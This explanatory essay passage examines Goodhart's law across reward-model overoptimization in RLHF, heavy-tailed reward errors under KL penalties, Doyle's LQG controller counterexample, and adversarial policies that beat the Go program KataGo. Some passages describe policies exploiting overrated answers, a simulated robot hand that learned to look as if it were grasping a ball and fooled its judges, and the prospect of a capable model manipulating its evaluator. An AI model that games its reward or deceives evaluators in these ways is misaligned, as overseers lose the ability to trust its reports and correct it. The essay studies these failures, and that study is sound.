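The part with K follows from a general inequality. For any function f, its average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old policy. Let f be t times an answer's value above average, for any positive t. The old policy picks answers without regard to their value, so the logarithm is at most t²τ²/2. This gives tG ≤ K + t²τ²/2, or

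G ≤ K/t + tτ²/2,

which is smallest at t = √(2K)/τ, where it equals τ√(2K).

The other part comes from counting the compared answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The best estimate of any other answer's value is the average, so choosing one gains nothing. About 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and no policy can do better than always picking the best of them. The gain is therefore at most τ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), by the same argument that limits the highest of n normal errors to √(2 log n).

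A simple procedure comes close to this bound. People compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which produces a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable answers at random and returns the highest-ranked one. For large K and M, the policy's gain is about τ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2.

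Random mistakes in the comparisons do not change the form of this result. The upper bound still holds because its derivation depends only on how many answers people compared. Each answer takes part in many comparisons, so its share of wins is reliable even if individual results are not, and the remaining mistakes in the ranking mostly involve answers of nearly equal value. Noise lowers the guaranteed gain by a constant factor when there are few comparisons, and its effect vanishes as their number grows. All this assumes that errors are independent across comparisons. If everyone who compares answers favors long ones too much, more comparisons will not remove that bias.

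### A test of the formula, and how far to optimize

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest training set had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts, and the smallest had 600 in all. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. They also tried an idealized version of reinforcement learning, which reweights the same answers by score.

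The peak gain was nearly linear in √(log M). For the smallest reward model with accurate labels, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Random noise that changed a third of the labels lowered the figure to about 95%. Across all settings, it ranged from 94.7% to 99.2%.

These results clearly rule out fast growth, but they are weaker evidence for growth as √(log M). A linear function of log M fitted the results for the smallest reward model about as well, and very slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is nearly linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With accurate labels, however, the square root fitted better for the two larger reward models.

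The table shows what the bound implies if τ = 1 and one answer in 1,000 suits a given prompt.

| Comparisons (M) | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible gain | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| KL at which the bound stops rising | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Best-of-n with the same KL | 18 | 165 | 1,600 | 16,000 |

With ten times as many comparisons, developers can justify about 2.3 more nats of KL, which in best-of-n means sampling ten times as many answers. The procedure that comes close to the bound can use only half of those extra nats. Developers cannot easily measure p, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a KL budget that already works than for setting the first one.

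The bound alone does not imply that quality falls as the policy moves further from its starting point. In the proof, the reward model gives each answer its expected value given all the comparisons, so it is calibrated, and a larger KL budget brings no benefit but does no harm. A decline like the one in 2022 requires a reward model whose estimates are worse than the expected values given its data.

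### Why a KL penalty cannot contain heavy-tailed errors

The bound τ√(2K) also depends on the values being normally distributed. If scores under the original policy have heavy tails, the average of exp(f) in the derivation is infinite for every positive t, so the inequality sets no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that no limit exists in this case: for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

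The construction changes the original policy very little. It raises the total probability of answers scoring above some very high t to c/t, and keeps relative probabilities the same among those answers and among the rest. The high-scoring answers then add at least about c to the average score, however large t is. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With heavy tails, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases.

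Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and let c = 10.

| Errors above | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under the original policy | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10²⁷ |
| Chance under the new policy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Rise in the average score | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| KL divergence, nats | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.0000004 |

If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would take at least 15²/2, or about 112 nats. True value hardly changes if it is light-tailed. For example, if true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that has moved 0.0003 nats can gain or lose at most 0.024 in average true value. So the score can rise sharply while the answers stay about as good, on average, as before training.

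The theorem applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy can produce any distribution over texts. But it shows only that there are policies that score highly without any real gain. To find one, training would have to come across answers that the original model almost never writes. Kwa and colleagues think a developer who caps the KL at a fixed value could still get no real gain. Once a policy earns a huge average score from a few overrated answers, making those answers more extreme raises the score more than improving all the others does.

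They suggest using bounded or light-tailed rewards to prevent this. That works if the extreme scores are mistakes. But a share-trading program's profits really do have heavy tails, so capping the reward would train it to ignore very large gains and losses.

### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed but has no upper limit. Suppose the learned reward U is the true value V plus an error X. With a penalty of β per nat, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and rescales. Because errors are independent of true value, the second factor has the same average at every level of true value, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The policy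 therefore reaches the same true value as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β, though it moves further from the original policy.

The second factor must have a finite average for every β. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential tails again fall short.

Independence matters even more. In the earlier example, half the answers are correct and all the errors are normally distributed. Correct answers score 1 on average, with an error standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers score 0 on average, with an error standard deviation of 1.25. The log odds that the trained policy gives a correct answer are then 1/β − 0.28/β². As β falls and the penalty weakens, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 71% at β = 0.56, returns to 50% at β = 0.28, and drops to 12% at β = 0.2.

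Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out how heavy the tails are in practice. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also ran an attack program that searches for the highest-scoring text. A policy that output the program's best text 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the original policy but raised its average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

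If the reward models of 2022 were also light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain why quality declined. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is that errors depended on quality, perhaps because training for high error activates features that people dislike. But they say those reward models may have had heavy tails.

### A limit on the score is not a guarantee of quality

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart, which seems to contradict the KL theorem. They consider scores whose chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/C)^θ), where C sets the scale. Normal tails have θ = 2, and any θ below 1 allows heavy tails. The average score of the best of n answers then grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). If θ = ½, going from 100 answers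 to 10,000 can quadruple this bound, but it stays finite.

Both results are correct, because best-of-n is a very restricted policy. It can make an answer at most n times as common as before. In the first column of the table above, the new policy makes the overrated answers 10 million times as common with a KL of only 0.15 nats. Best-of-2 has a slightly higher KL, 0.19 nats, but at most doubles the probability of any answer.

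The bound limits how much the score can be inflated, but it does not guarantee true value. The selection theorem for independent heavy-tailed errors still applies, so the winner's quality can return to the average while its score grows slowly. The bound also excludes power laws, whose tails are heavier than any it covers.

For training, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. With the most common version (order 2), the first two policies in the table would be 11.5 and 18.4 nats from the original, so making the errors more extreme no longer lowers the penalty. They tested this by raising a small reward model's scores to powers as high as the tenth, which preserves their order but makes the tails heavy. Rényi penalties of higher order kept the training score more closely in line with a stronger reward model's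 score than KL did. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the experiment shows how the penalty works but doesn't measure how often it is needed in practice.

### The geometry of the turning point

Quality can also peak and then decline without any random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces, and the corners of the shape are policies that never act at random.

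Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the measured reward fastest. The true reward rises too, as long as this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go further that way, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the measured reward. That new direction may lower the true reward.

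In a two-dimensional example, let x be the accuracy of a model's answers and y their length. The measured reward is x + y, but the true reward, meaning what people want, is x − y/2. Starting from zero, training raises accuracy and length equally, so the true reward reaches 0.5 when accuracy reaches its maximum of 1. After that, only length can grow, which keeps raising the measured reward but lowers the true reward to zero at y = 2 and below zero beyond that. The measured reward overvalued length from the start, but the true reward began to fall only once accuracy could no longer improve.

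Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, and found some decline in true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. The decline was less common when the two directions were close together.

This account leads to a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the measured reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the measured reward vector. In the example, θ is 72 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 1.41 on the way to the face and 1 along it, so the rule stops training at the peak. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to allow for every true reward within the angle, including those for which further training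 would have helped. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule no longer guarantees that training will stop before a decline.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and compare it with the measured one. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimization, and that a harmful outcome is the plausible default without one. The first claim is right if developers have only the scores. With enough trustworthy labels, however, they can find the turning point by experiment, and the successful forecast up to n = 60,000 shows that some extrapolation is possible. The claim about the default is weaker, because it depends on the error having a heavier tail than the goal, which the tests on real reward models did not find. The best argument for caution is that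 a much more capable model might start to manipulate its evaluator, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas could then stop holding.

### The pessimistic case

In the 2022 experiment, too much optimization produced poor answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would produce far worse results. The paper assumes that a designer gives the agent a fixed reward function that depends only on outcomes and contains only limited information about what the designer wants. It also assumes that the agent knows its environment well enough to choose the best policy for that reward.

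Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They assume that nearly all outcomes of such maximization are worth far less to people than the present world, and they call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between those two levels.

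Under their conditions, almost any fixed reward function leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits of information. The answer to one comparison provides at most one bit. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

This model resembles the one behind the √(log M) formula, but that formula never predicts a loss, because Aouad and colleagues assume that an answer nobody has compared is worth as much, on average, as the original model's answers. Marklund and colleagues assume that an outcome a powerful optimizer picks in ignorance is worth much less than what people already have. The first assumption is often more reasonable for a chatbot, since a nonsensical answer does little damage. The second is more plausible for an agent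 that runs an electricity grid, which is one of Marklund and colleagues' examples.

The amount of information needed is also debatable. A modest number of bits would be enough if a few general facts about what people value ruled out most bad outcomes. And designers don't have to keep the reward function fixed.

### What fresh labels change

Developers can collect new comparisons during training, using the current policy's answers, and retrain the reward model on them. This addresses distribution shift because the unfamiliar answers become part of the reward model's training data.

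Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain in gold score becomes

d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Fresh labels thus reduce only the extremal part of the loss, and selection for lucky errors continues as before. Taken literally, the formula also implies that k rounds multiply both the peak gain and the distance to the peak by k, which can't continue indefinitely as k grows. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add, and the researchers who proposed it expected it to fail for large k.

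In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. With a single round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. With four rounds it stayed positive, although most of the improvement came in the first three and some overoptimization remained at the end.

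Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But using only the latest comparisons also did much better than a single round, so collecting fresh comparisons helps beyond just adding data.

The best results came from starting each round with the original language model. When training continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, the policy could not recover from its early overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. A better reward model doesn't automatically undo behavior learned from a worse one, especially once the policy has lost much of its variety and rarely produces anything else.

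Fresh labels can also make data collection more efficient. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the reward model and the language model continually as comparisons came in. They used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels. But a large gain in label efficiency need not mean much better answers. If quality grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises √(log M) by only 11%.

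None of this corrects mistakes that people make when they compare answers. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. The people judging it approved, and they would have approved again if asked for more labels from the same viewing angle.

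## A feedback controller that handles noise but not model error

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, a standard problem in control engineering, the best policy is provably to act on a noisy signal as if it were true. This works because the controller's actions cannot change the error in the signal. That holds only if the model of the system is correct, however, and an example from 1978 shows that a model error of a few percent can make the controller fail completely.

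### Acting on an estimate as if it were the truth

For a drone meant to hover at a set height, the state is two numbers, its distance from that height and its vertical speed. "Linear" means the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the motor command, plus a random disturbance such as a gust. "Quadratic" means the cost adds up squared deviations and squared commands, so doubling a deviation quadruples its contribution. "Gaussian" means gusts and sensor errors are normally distributed around zero.

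The drone's altimeter gives only a noisy measurement of height, so the controller needs an estimate of the full state. A Kalman filter predicts the next state from the model and the last command, then moves that prediction part of the way toward the new reading. When the state is a single number, this is the Bayesian estimate used for investment projects, recomputed at every step with the prediction as the prior mean.

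If the state x were known exactly, the best controller would be the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which sets the command to u = −Kx, where K is a fixed set of weights. The best LQG controller uses the same rule with the filter's estimate x̂ in place of x, so u = −Kx̂. This substitution is called certainty equivalence.

A one-step example shows why this works. Suppose a command u moves the state from x to x + u, at a cost of (x + u)² + u². If the estimate x̂ has an error with variance P, the expected cost is

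(x̂ + u)² + u² + P.

No command affects P, so the best command is −x̂/2, the same as if x̂ were the true value of x. With x̂ = 6 and P = 4, the command is −3 and the expected cost is 22. Knowing x exactly would lower the average cost to 20, but the best command would still follow the same rule, −x/2.

The proof for many steps, as in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), rewrites the total expected cost as a part that no command can change plus a sum of squares. For a single-number state, each square has the form (uₜ + Kₜxₜ)², with a positive weight. The true state is the estimate plus an error that averages zero given the readings, and the command depends only on the readings, so

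E[(uₜ + Kₜxₜ)²] = E[(uₜ + Kₜx̂ₜ)²] + Kₜ²Pₜ.

Setting uₜ = −Kₜx̂ₜ makes the first term zero, and no controller can do better.

This argument requires that Pₜ not depend on past commands. In the LQG problem it does not, because the filter receives every command and the model gives its exact effect. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) notes that early writers often assumed this independence without checking it. Pₜ can depend on past commands even when the model is correct. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) proves that certainty equivalence is not optimal in a system where commands also affect what the sensor measures, and so change the size of the estimation error. The argument also depends on the quadratic cost. Near a cliff edge, where an error in one direction is far worse than in the other, a robot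 should keep further away the less certain its position is.

### Doyle's counterexample

The LQR controller also tolerates large errors in its model. One measure of this tolerance is the gain margin, which is how far the actuator's strength can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable, meaning that small deviations grow without limit. According to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), an LQR controller with full measurements stays stable if the actuator has more than half its expected strength. For some years it was unclear whether LQG controllers had any such guarantee. Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) showed that they do not.

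Doyle's system has two state variables and a sensor that measures only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v.

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and m is the strength of the actuator, which the designer believes is 1. The penalty per unit of time is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Without control, x₁ and x₂ grow exponentially.

The optimal command is −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates in proportion to the gap between the reading and x̂₁, with a factor of d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Two states and two estimates now evolve together, and they can be stable only if

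d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and

1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

The first condition fails when the actuator is too weak, and the second when it is too strong. If q and σ are both 1, df is about 17.9, so the second condition fails once m exceeds 1 + 1/17.9, or about 1.056. An actuator about 5.6% stronger than expected therefore destabilizes the optimal controller. The first condition holds for m down to 0.875, but the two conditions are necessary, not sufficient, and the full stability test gives a lower limit of about 0.92.

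| q and σ | Near 0 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess strength tolerated | 6.25% | 5.6% | 0.67% | 0.01% |
| Shortfall tolerated | 7.6% | 7.9% | 6.2% | 0.95% |

A larger q puts more weight on deviations relative to effort, and a larger σ makes the sensor more accurate relative to the disturbances. Both changes strengthen the controller's corrections, which engineers had often considered an improvement. Here they reduce the tolerance for excess strength to nearly zero.

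### How a small error sustains itself

When m is not 1, every command u gives the system an extra push of (m − 1)u that is missing from the filter's prediction. The estimation error then depends on the commands, which the optimality proof ruled out.

When q and σ are both 1, a constant unexpected push of 1 at the actuator makes the controller settle on a push of 17.9 in the same direction. An actuator that is 5.6% too strong adds an unexpected 0.056 for each unit commanded. At a command of 17.9, this adds about 1, which is enough to sustain the original push. If the actuator is 10% too strong, deviations double roughly every 7.6 units of time. If it is much too weak, the system oscillates with growing amplitude. In both cases, an existing deviation grows even without noise.

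Doyle also pointed out that the margins can be just as small for systems that are stable without a controller. A controller that destabilizes such a system is worse than no controller at all, so it fails even the weakest test of safety.

Measuring both state variables solves the problem in this example, because the filter is then unnecessary and the system is stable whenever m is above 2/f (0.47 when q is 1), with no upper limit. But Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* that when a controller acts at discrete intervals, as digital ones do, even measuring every state variable does not guarantee a fixed margin that holds for all systems.

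### Why small model errors can still be cheap

Doyle's result seems to conflict with a later one. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied controllers designed by fitting a model to data and then treating it as correct. This extends certainty equivalence from the state to the model, where it is not guaranteed to be optimal. They proved that if the model's errors are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most Cε². Halving ε therefore cuts this bound to a quarter.

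Both results hold because C and the largest allowable ε depend on the system. Each system that meets their conditions tolerates some error, but no single tolerance is small enough to work for all of them. Direct calculation shows both effects in Doyle's example. With q and σ set to 1, the table shows how much the controller's cost exceeds that of the best controller for the actual actuator. The best controller's cost is between about 365 and 394 at these strengths.

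| Excess actuator strength | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 2.6 | 10.7 | 64 | 222 | 1,886 | Unlimited |

Doubling the error from 1% to 2% roughly quadruples the extra cost, as the square law predicts. The law is no longer accurate near the gain margin, and an engineer who tested the controller on an actuator 2% too strong would see little sign of trouble.

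Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier method that designs the controller to allow for model error. The earlier method tolerates larger errors, but the guaranteed bound on its extra cost shrinks only in proportion to ε. The error in a model fitted to N samples typically shrinks as 1/√N, so the extra cost falls as 1/N with certainty equivalence, while the bound for the earlier method falls as 1/√N. The earlier method is therefore most useful when data are scarce.

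The amount of data needed can vary enormously. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues analysed a discrete-time system related to Doyle's example, in which one number, s, sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As s falls toward zero, the best possible cost approaches a constant, but the extra cost from learning the model grows as 1/(N·s^1.5), where N is the amount of data. Making s a hundred times smaller therefore requires a thousand times as much data for the same extra cost. No learning method can improve on this rate once N is large, and certainty equivalence eventually matches it.

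That holds only if the true system is among the models the designer considers. In another version, the designer fixes one actuator coefficient at the wrong value and fits the rest. More data then removes the random errors but doesn't correct the fixed coefficient, and the loss from that mistake grows without limit as s approaches zero.

### Paying for robustness

Doyle suggested designing the filter as if there were more noise than there really is. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) describes how the counterexample prompted a large effort in the 1980s to restore the lost margins. In Doyle's system the disturbance enters both variables equally, and exaggerating it makes the margins worse. If the designer instead assumes that it enters only the second variable, where the actuator acts, the filter gives less weight to the predicted effect of commands and more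 to the sensor, and the margins recover as the assumed disturbance grows.

| Assumed disturbance | Correct | 1, at actuator | 100, at actuator | 10,000, at actuator | 1 million, at actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess strength tolerated | 5.6% | 8% | 35% | 146% | 505% |
| Shortfall tolerated | 7.9% | 9% | 23% | 40% | 48% |
| Cost if m = 1 | 401 | 411 | 1,019 | 11,000 | 240,000 |

The last row uses the real noise, again with q and σ at 1. With nearly full recovery, the cost is about 600 times the optimal controller's because the filter passes on so much sensor noise. A moderate amount of recovery may still be worthwhile. The third design has a cost of 1,019 with a correct model and 1,088 when the actuator is 10% too strong, an error at which the LQG controller is unstable.

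Robust control makes this protection part of the objective. Its best-known form, H-infinity control, minimizes the cost under the worst disturbance in a set, usually all disturbances whose average power is below some limit. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this objective with that of LQG, which averages the cost over random noise.

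Designing for the worst disturbance also protects against model errors. When an actuator doesn't match its model, the controller's own commands produce an extra push that acts as a disturbance. If the controller's response to a push is at most γ times as large as the push at every frequency, an actuator error smaller than 1/γ cannot create a disturbance that sustains itself. The LQG controller in Doyle's example amplifies a constant push 17.9 times, so it cannot offer much protection.

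Making the controller robust worsens its performance under ordinary noise. For controllers with full measurements, Lee, Zhang and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on this average performance loss. Both bounds shrink as 1/γ⁴ when γ is large, so doubling the allowed amplification cuts the loss about sixteenfold. The loss tends to be small when commands can easily move every part of the state, and large when disturbances can easily move the system.

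*Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) describes the same problem at LIGO, an observatory whose mirrors need constant realignment. The LQG controllers calculated for one alignment loop had phase margins below 10 degrees. The phase margin is the smallest added phase lag that makes the loop unstable, and engineers usually want at least 30 degrees. Adding an H-infinity limit raised the margin to about 45 degrees but let through more noise. The calculations still suggest that a controller with the same phase margin as LIGO's hand-tuned one could reduce the loss of detection range from this loop about tenfold.

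### How far the comparison with proxies goes

A designer who picks the controller with the lowest cost predicted by a model is optimizing a proxy for the actual cost. In Doyle's system, the LQG controller has a predicted cost of 401, but its actual cost is about 2,250 when the actuator is 5.5% stronger than the model assumes. With the same actuator, the third design in the table above has a predicted cost of 1,019 and an actual cost of 1,054. This is an extremal failure because the prediction is far less accurate for the controller with the lowest predicted cost than for the more cautious third design.

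An LQG controller uses its noisy sensor readings to form one estimate of the state, then evaluates every possible command using that estimate. It does not measure each command separately and keep the one with the highest reading, so no command looks best merely because its own measurement was lucky. We can therefore learn little from the optimality proof about choosing among projects or answers that each have their own measurement error.

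It also takes the cost function as given. If the quadratic cost left out something people care about, the controller would neglect it even with a perfect model and no noise, and none of the margins in this section would reveal the problem. Such omissions are often the main concern with reward models.

The failure Doyle described also requires feedback over time. In the one-step example, an actuator 5.6% too strong would hardly change the cost, but in a feedback loop the same error recurs with every command. The loop also helps, because new readings keep correcting the estimate. Rescoring an answer with a reward model provides no such correction.

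Worst-case design covers only the disturbances and model errors that the designer thought to include. An opponent searching for a system's errors has no reason to stay within that set.

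## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs have been much stronger than any human for years. Yet they lose most games against opponents trained to find the positions they misjudge, even though some of those opponents lose to human amateurs.

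Most of this research has used KataGo, an open-source program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Because nobody can calculate the true chance in most positions, KataGo optimizes its own estimate. It also searches by playing out likely continuations and evaluating the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its estimates are most reliable for positions that occur in such games.

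The estimates are excellent in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage, according to the Hong Kong newspaper report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026).

### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could not inspect KataGo's network, but it could run that network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more and more.

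The first opponent took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second opponent against the repaired program, using 14% of KataGo's computing power. It also beat the unrepaired version:

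| KataGo's visits per move | No search | 4,096 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's wins | 100% | 97.3% | 82% | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but it is clear that more search helps KataGo without fully protecting it from opponents trained against it. With 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

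The second opponent exploits a rare kind of position in which a large ring of KataGo's stones is about to be captured. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before losing the ring. The opponent is otherwise weak and loses to amateurs.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both very strong programs. Humans can exploit the weakness more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone advantage, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

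### Average error and largest reachable error

Suppose each position is either won for the program with best play (V = 1) or lost (V = 0), and the program always moves to the position with the highest estimate, U = V + X. If the error X is smaller than ½ in magnitude in every position the program might reach, won positions score above ½ and lost ones below. From a won position, the program therefore always picks a move that keeps the win. It has another winning move after any reply, so it eventually wins against any opponent.

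A low average error gives no such guarantee. If the error is 1 in a share δ of the positions that occur in ordinary play, and 0 in all others, the average error is δ. This can be as small as we like while the largest error remains 1. An opponent changes how often each position occurs. If it makes no position more than r times as common as in ordinary play, then

average error against the opponent ≤ r × average error in ordinary play.

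Picking the best of n answers keeps r at or below n. An opponent that can steer the game has no such limit. r could be close to a million for a position that normally occurs once in a million.

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning exactly, except in one position in a million, where its estimate is 99% but it is certain to lose. The program evaluates 150 positions per game, and an opponent can steer it into one misjudged position in either 50% or 97% of games.

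| Opponent | Games with a misjudged position | Average error over all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.015% | 0.000001 |
| Steers successfully half the time | 50% | 0.0033 |
| Steers successfully 97% of the time | 97% | 0.0064 |

Against ordinary opponents, the mistake affects about one game in 6,700. Against the last opponent, it loses nearly every game, yet the average error over the positions in those games is still below 1%. (KataGo's real losses are less hidden than this, because its estimates are wrong for much of the game.)

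An opponent may need only a few moves to steer the program into a mistake. If it has ten reasonable moves each turn and chooses at random, it will follow any given sequence of six moves once in a million attempts on average. If it can predict the program's replies, it can follow that sequence every time. It doesn't need to know in advance where the mistake is, because it would come across one after about 6,700 ordinary games on average. Training could then make that win routine, much as training can make a rare wrong answer common when a faulty checker always accepts it.

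### Why shrinkage and repeated scoring do not help

Shrinkage corrects an estimate according to how wrong such estimates usually are. Suppose that in ordinary play, only one in 100,000 of the positions estimated at 99% is misjudged. A calibrated correction then lowers the estimate from 99% to 98.999%. But if an opponent steers so successfully that half the positions with this estimate are misjudged, the calibrated figure is about 50%. The right correction depends on which positions arise, and the opponent controls that. Even a larger correction would not change the program's moves if it shrank every estimate by the same fraction.

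Averaging repeated scores of a position doesn't correct the network's error because the network, like a reward model, gives the same position the same score every time. Adding random noise to each score wouldn't help, since averaging would remove only the added noise and leave the original error. By default, KataGo averages its suggested moves over rotated and reflected versions of the board, and it still loses. Search helps more because it evaluates different positions, including later ones in which the danger may be easier to see.

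### Attempts to repair the program

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions like those the opponent exploited. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against this network, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

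Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training a new opponent against KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They trained new opponents against each defence:

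| Defence | Program's visits per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These results come from several opponents. The one in the first row found a new mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others all used variations on the ring.

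The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won 4% when the program used 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by FAR.AI, the opponent in the second row won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But the attacks still took much less computing power than training the program. The opponent that won 81% used less than 5% as much, and the one that won 42% used 26%.

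Each round of training taught KataGo to beat the opponents it had already met, usually in more than 95% of games with enough search. This did not carry over to slightly different rings, though a human who understands one can easily handle the others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because training a program only against itself does little to make it explore unusual positions. They think training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work. The bottleneck is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

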